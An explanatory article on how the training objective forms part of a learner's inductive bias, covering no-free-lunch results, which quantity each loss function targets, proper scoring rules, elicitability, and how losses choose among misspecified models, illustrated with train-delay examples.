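# The training objective as part of a model's inductive bias

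## What inductive bias is and where the training objective enters

In machine learning, inductive bias is everything apart from the training data that makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another. A thousand labelled photographs do not determine how a program should label the next one. The label it chooses also depends on the form of the model, the way the program searches for a good version of that model, and the training objective, a formula that scores every candidate model. Training is the search for the candidate with the best score.

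The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the observed examples. Bias in this sense does not imply prejudice. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), a review of biases in AI, calls this a very limited sense of the word because it covers only the choice among conclusions that the data already permit. Mitchell's examples of useful biases included knowledge of the domain, a preference for simplicity, and the intended use of whatever the program learns. Teaching slides from Washington State University set the loose definition beside a stricter textbook one, in which inductive bias is a minimal set of assertions that, together with the training examples, logically entails the learner's answer on each new case.

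### Why data alone cannot fix a generalisation

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal is tasty. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight possible kinds. Someone has tasted six of them and wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. Those two can be labelled in four ways, all consistent with the six tastings, and any prediction rule picks one of the four. Its prediction is right about both bowls under one of the four possible true labellings, right about one bowl under two of them, and wrong about both under the last. Every rule therefore has an error rate of exactly one half when averaged over the four.

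Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert, who published the best-known ones in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion with good reason, because the average gives every labelling equal weight, which amounts to assuming from the start that nothing about unseen cases can be learned from experience. A weaker conclusion still holds: no learner that uses only data does well in every situation where some other such learner does well. Riddle (1998) draws the practical consequence in lecture notes, that a learner without prior assumptions about its target has no rational basis for classifying anything new.

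The theorems also assume a condition on the loss function, which determines how to count mistakes. In the oatmeal case, a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. Sterkenburg and Grünwald caution that the results as stated need not hold for other loss functions, and *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) also places conditions on the loss function.

### Learner, model and objective

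*Learning by Design* (Enni and Assent, 2021) separates the *learner* from the *model*. The learner is a program, written by people, that takes in training data and produces a model. The model then does the task, such as classifying photographs or forecasting delays. The *architecture* is the form of the model, such as its layers and the connections between them. The *parameters* are numbers that the architecture leaves unset, and a *parameterisation* gives a value to each of them. The *model class* is the set of all functions that the architecture can express. For straight lines y = a + bx, the pair a = 2, b = 0.5 is a parameterisation, and the model class is the set of all non-vertical lines.

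A *loss function*, written ℓ below, is the penalty for a single prediction, given the true outcome. The *training objective* is the full quantity that training minimises or maximises. It usually consists of the average loss on the training set plus any penalties, for instance on large parameter values, and it may come with constraints:

J(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ)) + λ · P(θ)

Here θ is a parameterisation, f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's prediction for the i-th of n training examples, yᵢ is the true outcome, P is a penalty and λ is its weight. Once the data and the architecture are fixed, J depends only on θ, so it ranks the parameterisations. θ ranks above θ′ when J(θ) is smaller than J(θ′), and the two tie when the values are equal. If training maximises a reward instead, the order is reversed. Doubling J or adding a constant to it does not change the ranking.

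The goal is a model with a low *expected loss*, the average of ℓ over the whole distribution from which new cases come. Nobody can calculate this average because the distribution is unknown, so the average loss on the training set serves as an estimate. How good the estimate is depends on the model class. Suppose the class contains N classifiers and the n training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the new cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the classifier with the fewest training errors then has, on average over samples, an error rate at most √(ln N / 2n) above that of the best classifier in the class. With a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, that is about 2.6 percentage points. The guarantee is relative to the best classifier in the class, so if that classifier is poor, the chosen one will be poor too.

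They add that a learner that picks the classifier with the *most* training errors approaches the worst classifier in the class, under the same bound. The data and model class are the same as before, but the ranking of classifiers is reversed.

### A worked example

Five trains arrive 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 minutes late. A model with one parameter, c, predicts that every train will be c minutes late. No value of c fits all five delays.

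| Prediction | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| c = 3 | 275 | 8.2 |
| c = 10 | 226 | 12 |

Under squared error, the penalties for c = 10 are 81, 64, 49, 36 and 900, which average 226. For c = 3 they are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 1,369, which average 275, nearly all of it from the one very late train, so c = 10 is better. Under absolute error, the penalties for c = 10 are 9, 8, 7, 6 and 30 minutes, which average 12. For c = 3 they are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 37, which average 8.2, so c = 3 is better. Each is the best possible constant under its own loss, because the mean minimizes average squared error and the median minimizes average absolute error, as the next section explains. With the same data and model class, the forecast for the sixth train is ten minutes under squared error and three under absolute error.

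The effect also appears in neural networks. In *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, Raymond (2025) trained identical small networks on one synthetic regression problem with five common loss functions, including squared error, and each loss produced a different fitted curve.

### Which parts of a learner make up its bias

Enni and Assent divide the making of a model into eight design choices: its purpose, the training data, the representation of the data, the architecture, the optimisation objective, the learning algorithm, the form of the output, and the evaluation (covered in the section "Training objective, evaluation metric and intended purpose"). In their account, the architecture and the objective make up the inductive bias. The architecture is included because it determines what kinds of pattern the model can use, and the objective because it determines how different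 parameterisations of the same architecture compare.

Enni and Assent's running example is an imaginary photo classifier modelled on AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network. The designers choose a convolutional architecture, which applies the same small filters all over the image, because they expect neighbouring pixels to form informative patterns. Their objective combines a loss that rewards a high probability on the correct label with a penalty on large parameters. The penalty is meant to reduce overfitting, in which a model fits accidents in the training set. Enni and Assent write that an objective should account for the kinds of error a model can make, their relative costs, and any constraints on the parameters. If the objective omits an important goal, the learner may produce a model that fails to meet that goal.

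*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a longer list, with four components: architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation. In a small experiment, they trained a standard fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have separated the two classes by shape, position or the number of white pixels. It learned position, and failed once the objects moved. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, so a different architecture would have changed the outcome here. The loss can matter too, because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor, according to Geirhos and colleagues. A modified loss can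 force the network to use all the available information.

The two lists agree on architecture and objective. Geirhos and colleagues also count the training data as bias, which makes sense for someone who wants to know everything that changes what a network learns, but it blurs Mitchell's distinction between the examples and everything else. The disagreement over optimisation is deeper. Enni and Assent argue that the learning algorithm implies no behaviour of its own for the model, because the objective already determines which parameterisation is optimal and the algorithm only finds it more or less efficiently. They acknowledge that two algorithms may end at parameterisations of different quality, since reaching the global optimum is often not guaranteed.

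Their own example fits this claim badly. It lists dropout, the practice of switching off random units during training, under "learning algorithm". The stated reason is that dropout forces the network to learn features that do not depend on particular other units, which is an effect on what the model learns. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps on random batches of data, biases networks towards simple functions, and that the step size affects which patterns they learn. The claim also assumes a single optimum. If many parameterisations achieve the same best value, the objective does not determine which one training finds. The section "How the loss function chooses among models that fit the data equally well" examines this case.

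Recent papers tend to include more than the architecture among the sources of inductive bias. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes inductive biases as a prior over functions, meaning a preference for some of the many functions that fit the data. It mentions the optimiser, the objective and the initial parameter values as sources of this preference, along with the architecture.

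### An assumption about the world, or a statement of the task?

Not everyone accepts that the objective is a bias. In his 1997 textbook, which Enni and Assent quote, Mitchell says that a program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. P is part of the problem, because somebody has to state what counts as doing well before learning can begin. If the training objective is simply P, it makes no assumption about the data.

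In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg argues that the choice of outputs and loss function comes before the design of the learning algorithm and defines the inductive problem. The problem that the data do not settle the answer arises only in the next step, when one has to generalise under the chosen criterion. On this reading, even a fairness requirement built into the loss can count as a refined goal. In their joint paper, Sterkenburg and Grünwald accordingly reserve "inductive bias" for the choice of model class. They consider the objection that minimising training error is itself a substantive bet that the evidence so far is not misleading. They reply that one may call this a "meta-bias", but that it rests on the assumption, already part of the problem statement, that the examples are independent draws from one distribution.

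Raymond disagrees, arguing that choosing an algorithm, a loss and a model class means making assumptions about the data. He calls the loss the "most salient example" of a procedural bias. The term comes from Gordon and desJardins's *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (1995), which distinguishes representational bias, which defines the hypotheses a learner can consider, from procedural bias, which determines the order in which it considers them. Procedural bias consists of the search operators and the ordering that an evaluation function gives the hypotheses, which is the same as the ranking by J.

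Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Gordon and desJardins widened Mitchell's definition of bias to cover any factor that influences which hypothesis is selected, including agreement with the data. Under Mitchell's narrower definition, a loss that only measures agreement is hardly a bias when several hypotheses fit the data perfectly. All four oatmeal labellings, for example, have zero training errors, so an error count ranks them equally. But no constant matches all five train delays, so none would satisfy strict consistency, and the loss determines which imperfect fit is chosen. Mitchell also lists "intended use" among the useful biases, which suggests that he did not mean to exclude the task.

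Whether a choice of loss expresses the task or a belief about the data depends on whether the loss reflects a cost that somebody will bear. If the railway pays a refund for every minute of delay and wants to budget for it, five forecasts of the mean, ten minutes, add up to the true total of 50, while five forecasts of the median, three minutes, add up to 15. Squared error, which yields the mean, then only expresses the task. If the railway instead wants to know the underlying typical delay and suspects that "40" is a clerk's slip for "4", choosing absolute error expresses a belief about how the data came about, though the formula is the same whatever the reason for choosing it.

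An experiment in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a training objective does more than specify the task. The researchers trained small networks on standard image collections in two ways. Some networks classified the images in the usual way. Others were trained with squared error to output the class number directly, and the researchers rounded the output to the nearest class. The second group was less accurate, even though the images and correct answers were identical. Two objectives for the same task therefore gave different results, but the form of the output also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

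Sterkenburg concedes that formulating the problem and designing the algorithm are hard to separate cleanly in real systems. One reason is that designers choose losses partly for convenience. Gradient descent needs a loss that varies smoothly with the parameters, and Enni and Assent note that designers sometimes accept an objective that represents the task less accurately because it is easier to optimise. The task reading is right about a loss that matches the user's actual costs. When the loss is a substitute for those costs, its ranking also reflects a guess that low values of the substitute will go with low real costs.

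## What each loss function asks a model to predict

If a model class is flexible enough to contain the best possible prediction for every input, and training finds it, the loss function determines what that prediction is. The section "How the objective chooses among models that cannot fit the data exactly" drops this assumption.

The assumption makes it possible to treat each input separately. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, write the expected loss of a model in two stages. They first average the loss over the outcomes that can occur with a fixed input x, then average the results over all inputs. A model that minimizes the first average at every x also minimizes the second. The remaining problem is to find the number c that has the lowest expected loss as a prediction of an outcome Y with a known distribution. In the example of the five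 trains, which were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 minutes late, there are no inputs, and each delay has probability 1/5.

### Predicting a single number

For squared error, the expected loss of any prediction c splits into two parts:

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)²

The variance does not depend on c, and the second term is zero only when c is the mean. For the five trains the variance is 226. A forecast of 3 minutes adds (10 − 3)² = 49, which gives the average of 275 in the earlier table.

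The mean can be a value that never occurs. If an image is equally likely to belong to class 2 and class 8, the best output under squared error is 5. This may be partly why Teney and colleagues' networks did worse when they output a class number under squared error.

For absolute error, raising c by a small step increases the error by that step for every outcome below c and reduces it by the same step for every outcome above. The average error therefore falls while more than half of the probability lies above c, and rises once more than half lies below. The minimum is at the median, which is 3 minutes here. If the last train had been 400 minutes late, the median would still be 3, while the mean would be 82.

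Pinball loss is a version of absolute error that can weight underestimates and overestimates differently. For a prediction c and a setting α between 0 and 1, the penalty is α(y − c) when the outcome y is above c and (1 − α)(c − y) when it is below. Raising c slightly adds 1 − α per unit to the loss for each outcome below c and removes α per unit for each outcome above. These changes balance when a share α of the probability lies below c, so the best prediction is the α-quantile. With α = 0.9, a minute of underestimation is penalized nine times as heavily as a minute of overestimation ("How the objective sets the cost of different errors" discusses why someone might want that). Between 4 and 40 minutes there are four trains below c and one above, so each extra minute adds 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 to the total loss and removes 0.9. The loss therefore keeps falling until c reaches 40. The average pinball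 loss is 6.9 at 3 minutes, 6.0 at 10 and 3.0 at 40.

Huber loss is a compromise between squared and absolute error. It is quadratic for errors up to a threshold and linear beyond it. Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, calls the best prediction under this loss the Huber mean. With a threshold of 3 minutes, the Huber mean for the five trains is 3.25 minutes. Taggart's employer, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, adopted Huber loss for temperature forecasts because it preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, and errors of 9°C and 0°C to errors of 8°C and 4°C. Average absolute error ranks the first pair the other way (1 against 0.8), and average squared error does the same for the second (40.5 against 40). Huber loss with a threshold of 3°C matches both preferences.

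When the outcome is a class label, the simplest choice is zero-one loss, the error count from the oatmeal example. The expected loss from predicting label c is 1 − P(Y = c), so the best prediction is the most likely class. That prediction is the same whether the class has a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

Zero-one loss can't distinguish between predictions of a continuous outcome, because an exact hit has probability zero and every prediction scores 1. One fix is to count a prediction as right if it falls within some tolerance of the outcome. Gneiting explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2010) that the best prediction is then the midpoint of the interval most likely to contain the outcome, among intervals twice as wide as the tolerance. For the trains, a tolerance of 1.5 minutes makes 2.5 minutes the best forecast, because four of the five delays are within 1.5 minutes of it.

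| Loss | Best prediction | For the five trains |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | mean | 10 min |
| Absolute error | median | 3 min |
| Pinball loss, α = 0.9 | 0.9 quantile | 40 min |
| Huber loss, threshold 3 | Huber mean | 3.25 min |
| Zero-one loss, tolerance 1.5 | midpoint of the fullest interval | 2.5 min |

### Predicting probabilities

A model can also output a probability. Let p be the true probability of an event and q the probability that the model reports. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Its expected value is

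p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest at q = p. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Its expected value is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), and the slope of this in q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum is again at q = p.

One train in five was more than five minutes late. If the probability that a train is late is 0.2, the expected Brier score is 0.16 for a prediction of 0.2, 0.20 for a prediction of 0, and 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5. The corresponding expected log losses are 0.50, infinity and 0.69. Both expected losses are lowest when the model predicts the true probability, but only log loss is infinite when the model assigns zero probability to something that happens.

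Absolute error does not have this property. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is 0.32 for the honest report of 0.2 and 0.20 for a report of 0. The report that minimizes it is the median of the outcome, which is 0 or 1 unless the two are equally likely.

The general term for a loss that favours honest probabilities is a *proper scoring rule*. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it as follows. Let S(P, y) be the penalty for forecasting the distribution P when y occurs, and let S(P, Q) be the average penalty when outcomes really come from Q. The rule is proper if

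S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. For a numerical outcome such as a delay, meteorologists mostly use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for the events "at most x minutes" over every x.

The result also holds for models with inputs. Waghmare and Ziegel show that only strictly proper rules guarantee that minimising the expected score recovers the true distribution of the outcome for each input. They add that proper rules with the same ideal answer still have "different inductive biases" when data are limited.

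A small experiment suggests how large such differences can be. In *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, Sarkar (2026) trained the same network on images of handwritten digits with log loss and with two other strictly proper losses. With clean labels, log loss reached 96.3% accuracy and the other two both reached 96.7%. When Sarkar changed 40% of the training labels to the next digit up, log loss reached 69.8% and the other two about 73%. The second gap may be noise, because there were only five runs per loss and accuracy varied by several points between runs. Experiments with other proper scores on language models appear in "Objectives for pretraining language models".

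### Which quantities have a loss of their own

Forecasters call a loss for single-number predictions a scoring function. It is *consistent* for a quantity such as the mean if predicting the true value of that quantity gives the lowest expected loss, whatever the distribution of the outcome. It is *strictly consistent* if every other prediction has a higher expected loss. A quantity is *elicitable* if some strictly consistent scoring function exists for it. The mean, the median and the other quantiles are elicitable. *Characterizing M-estimators* (2022) proves that, under general conditions, fitting a model by minimising its average loss recovers the intended quantity if and only if the loss is strictly consistent for it.

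Squared error is far from the only loss that leads to the mean. Take any strictly convex function φ, meaning one whose graph curves upwards everywhere, and let the loss be

S(c, y) = φ(y) − φ(c) − φ′(c)(y − c)

For a strictly convex function φ, the loss for predicting c when the outcome is y can be defined as φ(y) − φ(c) − φ′(c)(y − c), which is the height of φ above its tangent at c, measured at y. Losses of this form are called Bregman functions. If the outcome has mean m, the expected loss of predicting c exceeds that of predicting m by φ(m) − φ(c) − φ′(c)(m − c). This is the height of φ above the same tangent, measured at m, so it is positive unless c = m. Bregman functions are therefore consistent for the mean, meaning that predicting the mean minimizes expected loss. Gneiting credits Leonard Savage with the converse, published in 1971, that no other losses are consistent for the mean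 under mild smoothness conditions.

Setting φ(c) = c² gives squared error. Krüger and Ziegel (2019), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, list other members of the family, including log loss for yes-or-no outcomes and the losses that belong to the Poisson and exponential distributions. Log loss qualifies because the probability of an event is the mean of an outcome coded as 0 or 1. Quantiles have their own family, which consists of pinball loss applied after any increasing transformation. For example, the absolute error of log-delays also leads to the median delay.

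Losses in the Bregman family differ in how the penalty changes with scale. Suppose one forecast is 2 when the outcome is 1, and another is 20 when the outcome is 10. Fissler and colleagues' formulas imply that the second forecast's loss is 100 times the first's under squared error, 10 times under the Poisson loss, and the same under the loss for the gamma distribution. The ideal prediction is the same under all three, so these differences matter only for models that miss it.

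Some useful quantities have no strictly consistent loss. One is conditional value-at-risk, also known as expected shortfall, a popular measure of financial risk. It is the average outcome within the worst part of a distribution, such as the worst 5% of days. Gneiting proved that it is not elicitable. To see why, suppose trains on line A are always 4 minutes late, while trains on line B are on time three times out of four and 8 minutes late otherwise. On both lines, the average delay over the worst half of journeys is 4 minutes. If a loss were strictly consistent for this quantity, 4 would be the best prediction for each line. It would also be the best prediction for a passenger who picks a line by tossing a coin, because that passenger's expected loss is the average of the expected losses on the two lines. But the passenger's worst half of journeys consists of 8-minute delays (an eighth of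 all journeys) and 4-minute delays (three eighths), which average 5 minutes, so no such loss exists.

The variance fails the same test. A train that is always on time and one that is always 10 minutes late both have a variance of zero, but a random mixture of the two does not.

A model can learn the variance or expected shortfall of Y if it predicts two numbers instead of one. For variance, the two numbers can be the mean of Y and the mean of Y², which are both elicitable and together determine the variance. No such conversion is available for expected shortfall. However, Fissler and Ziegel (2015) proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that expected shortfall and the matching quantile together have strictly consistent losses under mild conditions. This refuted a conjecture that this kind of case was generally impossible. A network with two outputs can therefore learn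 expected shortfall, but a network with one output trained on a single-number loss cannot be relied on to do so.

### Gneiting's simulation

What happens when the forecast and the loss do not belong together? Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. The value on day t is the square of Z(t), a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²(t). The variance changes from day to day:

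σ²(t) = 0.20 · Z(t − 1)² + 0.75 · σ²(t − 1) + 0.05

In the long run σ² averages 1. Three forecasters compete. The statistician knows the formula and the current σ², and forecasts the true mean, σ². The optimist forecasts 5 every day, and the pessimist 0.05. Gneiting scored their forecasts by squared error, absolute error, absolute percentage error (the error divided by the outcome) and relative error (the error divided by the forecast). A fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", has the same information as the statistician, but also knows which score applies and adapts the forecast to it.

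| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician easily wins on squared error, but the pessimist, who knows nothing, does slightly better on absolute error and much better on percentage error. The optimist beats the statistician on relative error.

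The pessimist beats the statistician because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the statistician forecasts the mean. The square of a normal draw is usually small and occasionally very large, so its median is only 0.455σ², less than half its mean of σ². The statistician's forecasts are therefore too high for this loss, and their average error is about 0.97 when σ² averages 1. Forecasting zero would give an average error of 1, the average outcome, and the pessimist's forecast of 0.05 lowers that to 0.96. Mr. Bayes, who forecasts 0.455σ², reaches 0.86.

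Relative error divides by the forecast, which favors high forecasts. The optimist's average error of 4.35 shrinks to 0.87 when divided by the forecast of 5, while the pessimist's 0.96 grows to about 19 when divided by the forecast of 0.05. The best forecast under this score is 2.366σ², more than five times the median. Percentage error divides by the outcome instead, so outcomes close to zero dominate the average, and the best forecast is the smallest positive number available. The effects are milder in the example of the five trains, where the best forecast is 2 minutes under percentage error and 40 minutes under relative error.

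The mismatch also occurs in practice. In three surveys of businesses from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error to judge forecasts, apparently without wanting the low forecasts it favours. *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2025) studies a measure common in environmental science and engineering, and proves that the best constant prediction under it is either one standard deviation above the mean or one below it. For the five trains, that means forecasting either 25 minutes late or 5 minutes early.

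In weather forecasting, for example, researchers use a score called SEEPS to judge rainfall forecasts, including those of machine-learning models. Such scores base their penalties on how often it rains at each place, so that a forecaster gains nothing by always predicting the same thing. As a result, the best forecast depends on the local climate as well as on tomorrow's weather. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) shows that, for identical probabilities of rain tomorrow, SEEPS can favour much wetter forecasts in dry climates and much drier ones in wet climates. Taggart and Loveday warn that a system tuned to such a score may score better by shifting its forecasts in this way, without having any better information about the weather.

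### Reading a loss as an assumption about noise

A loss is also commonly explained as an assumption about noise. Suppose each outcome is the model's prediction plus random noise from a normal distribution with fixed variance σ². The probability density of an outcome y given a prediction c is then proportional to exp(−(y − c)²/2σ²), and its negative logarithm is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Minimising the average squared error therefore picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. Absolute error corresponds to Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution. Pinball loss corresponds to a lopsided version, the asymmetric Laplace distribution, as Sriram notes in *A Sandwich Likelihood Correction for Bayesian Quantile Regression* (2015).

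On this reading, someone who picks squared error believes that a 40-minute delay is next to impossible when the others are under five, while absolute error allows for it. The correspondence is algebraically exact, and it is useful when the noise has the assumed form. Fissler and colleagues argue, with support from a simulation, that a loss derived from the true distribution tends to be better at detecting which of two models is superior.

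But predicting the mean minimizes expected squared error whether or not the noise is Gaussian. The derivation above needed only a finite variance, and Gneiting's statistician gets the lowest squared error on data that are far from Gaussian. Similarly, the Poisson loss on Krüger and Ziegel's list is minimized in expectation by the mean of any non-negative outcome, even one that does not follow a Poisson distribution. If the goal is to predict the mean, squared error should not be rejected only because the errors appear skewed.

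The opposite mistake, which is probably more common, is to treat absolute error as a more robust way of estimating the same quantity as squared error. Squared error targets the mean and absolute error targets the median. These are equal under Laplace noise because it is symmetric, but they differ on skewed data, such as the train delays, and more data from the same distribution would not close the gap.

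Reading a loss as a noise model is least reliable when someone uses the assumed distribution for more than the quantity the loss targets. *Expected Shortfall under the Asymmetric Laplace Working Likelihood in Bayesian Quantile Regression* (2026) tests this by reading pinball loss as asymmetric Laplace noise and using that noise model to compute 95% intervals for expected shortfall. The simulation covered five distributions, with 1,000 datasets of 2,512 observations for each. The intervals contained the true value 95.9% of the time when the noise really was asymmetric Laplace, but 0.0% of the time for each of the other four distributions, and larger samples did not help. Pinball loss contains information about only one quantile, so the rest of the distribution came from the assumption. The estimate of that quantile stays centred on the usual estimate even when the noise model is wrong, although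 its stated uncertainty is off.

Every probability model defines a loss, its negative logarithm, but *General Bayesian Loss Function Selection and the use of Improper Models* (2021) points out that not every loss comes from a probability model. Tukey's biweight loss, a standard choice for data with outliers, levels off for large errors, so an error of a thousand adds no more loss than an error of a hundred. The matching density would have to stay at the same positive height out to infinity, so its total probability would be infinite. Relative error has no matching distribution for a different reason. The area under exp(−|y − c|/c) grows in proportion to c, so turning it into a probability density adds log c to the loss, which changes the best forecast. *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) uses Tukey's loss in place of the likelihood in Bayesian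 inference, so it needs no noise distribution.

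## How the objective chooses among models that cannot fit the data exactly

A model is *misspecified* when its model class does not contain the process that produced the data. If no parameterisation gives the best possible prediction for every input, the trained model will predict less well than that on some inputs, and the loss function determines which ones. Two losses can then lead to different parameterisations even if the same prediction is ideal under both.

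### Fitting a line to a curve

Suppose y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is y = wx, a line through the origin. There is no noise, so the mean and median of y for a given x are both x², which makes x² the ideal prediction under both squared and absolute error. No single value of w gives this prediction for every x, because fitting a given input x exactly requires w = x, so larger inputs need a steeper line.

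The squared error at x is (x² − wx)² = x²(x − w)². Its average over all inputs is 1/5 − w/2 + w²/3, which is lowest at w = 0.75. This is the average of the ideal slopes, each weighted by x². The absolute error at x is x|x − w|, so the best w is the median of the ideal slopes, each weighted by x. Half of that weight lies below w when w² = 1/2, which gives w ≈ 0.71. Dividing the squared error by x² leaves (x − w)², and the best w is the plain average, 0.5. The division scales the loss of every prediction at x by the same factor, so it keeps the ideal prediction there the same and only changes how much an error at x counts relative to errors at other inputs.

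| Loss | Best w | Prediction at x = 0.2 (truth 0.04) | Prediction at x = 1 (truth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Absolute error | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Squared error / x² | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Under all three losses, the shallowest line is best at x = 0.2 and the steepest is best at x = 1. This kind of agreement is general for predictions of a single number. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2018) explains that, given mild conditions, a forecast that lies between the true value and a rival forecast has the lower expected loss under any strictly consistent loss. The losses in the table differ only in how they trade errors at one input against errors at another.

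Adding a second term, so that the model is y = wx + vx², ends the disagreement because w = 0, v = 1 has zero loss under all three objectives. More data would not have helped, since squared error would still give w = 0.75 in the one-term model with a million points. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) makes the same point about misspecified models in general. The range of the inputs does matter. If x ran from 0 to 2, squared error would give w = 1.5 in the one-term model, while the best two-term model would stay the same.

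The effect also occurs with noisy data, and among losses that all target the mean. In *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, Patton (2019) fits a straight line with an intercept to outcomes that equal X² plus normal noise, where X is normal with mean 1 and variance 1. He uses Bregman losses with a shape parameter a, which weight small errors in proportion to exp(a × forecast). With a = 0, the loss is squared error and the best line has slope 2. With a = −0.5, errors at low forecasts count for more and the best slope is 1. With a = 0.25, errors at high forecasts count for more and the best slope is 4. If X has mean 0 instead, the best line is flat for every value of a, so the losses can share a best line even when the model is misspecified.

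A model can also be wrong about the data and still match the quantities that the loss targets. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, a 2025 paper, considers losses that target the mean of Y and the mean of Y² together. A normal distribution can have any mean and variance, so all such losses lead to the same normal distribution, even if the data are not normal. A Poisson distribution has a single parameter, which is both its mean and its variance. The five train delays have a mean of 10 and a mean square of 326. A Poisson distribution needs a parameter of 10 to match the mean and about 17.6 to match the mean square, so the fitted parameter depends on how the loss weights the two.

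### Maximum likelihood as a projection

For models that output a whole distribution, minimising log loss is maximum likelihood. Under misspecification, it finds the member of the model class that is closest to the data distribution, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is

KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ) dx

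It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Let g be the distribution of the data and p_θ the model's distribution under the parameterisation θ. The expected log loss is then

−E_g[log p_θ(Y)] = H(g) + KL(g ‖ p_θ)

where H(g) is the entropy of g, the expected log loss of someone who forecasts g itself. The entropy does not depend on θ, so the parameterisation with the lowest expected log loss is the one with the smallest KL(g ‖ p_θ). Geometrically, this resembles projecting a point onto a surface that does not contain it.

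Statisticians call this closest parameterisation the *pseudo-true parameter*. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces the result to Huber in 1967 and White in 1982, and calls the parameter "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification". In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) warn that pseudo-true values, including those that come from other objectives, often differ from the quantity an economist wants to know. In one of their examples, a researcher fits a logistic curve to the probability of an outcome at several input values to predict the probability at two new ones. If the true curve is not logistic, the fitted curve cannot match every observed probability, and the weights in the objective determine which ones it matches best.

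Andrews and colleagues then ask when a Bayesian who knew the data distribution perfectly would treat the pseudo-true value as the true one. In the class of priors they study, this requires a prior belief that the misspecification is negligible, and small changes to the prior can undo the result. They propose intervals around the pseudo-true value that widen as the model's fit worsens. Their objection is serious for causal effects and for predictions far from the data. It has less force when new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones and log loss is the error that matters, because the closest model in KL divergence is then the best one by definition.

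Because log loss has no upper limit, it also makes the fitted model sensitive to rare events. The normal distribution that maximises the likelihood of the five train delays has mean 10 and variance 226. A narrower distribution would have made the 40-minute delay almost impossible, but this one is so wide that it gives a probability of about 25% to a train arriving early, although none did. Other proper scoring rules correspond to other measures of closeness. Jewson notes that when the model is misspecified, they lead to different parameters from log loss, with different sensitivity to outliers.

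### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. If p is the target and q the model, KL(p ‖ q) is the *forward* KL and KL(q ‖ p) the *reverse* KL. Forward KL averages over what the target produces, so it is large when the model gives a low probability to something common in the target. Reverse KL averages over what the model produces, so it is large when the model often produces something rare in the target.

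A standard illustration is a target with two peaks and a model with only one. Let the target be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1 and means −3 and 3, and let the model be a single Gaussian with mean μ and variance s². Apart from terms that do not depend on the model, the forward KL is

½ log s² + E_p[(X − μ)²] / (2s²)

This is lowest when μ and s² equal the mean and variance of the target, which are 0 and 10. Of that variance, 1 is the variance within each peak and 9 is the squared distance of each peak from the centre. The fitted Gaussian puts about 25% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the target has 2.3%.

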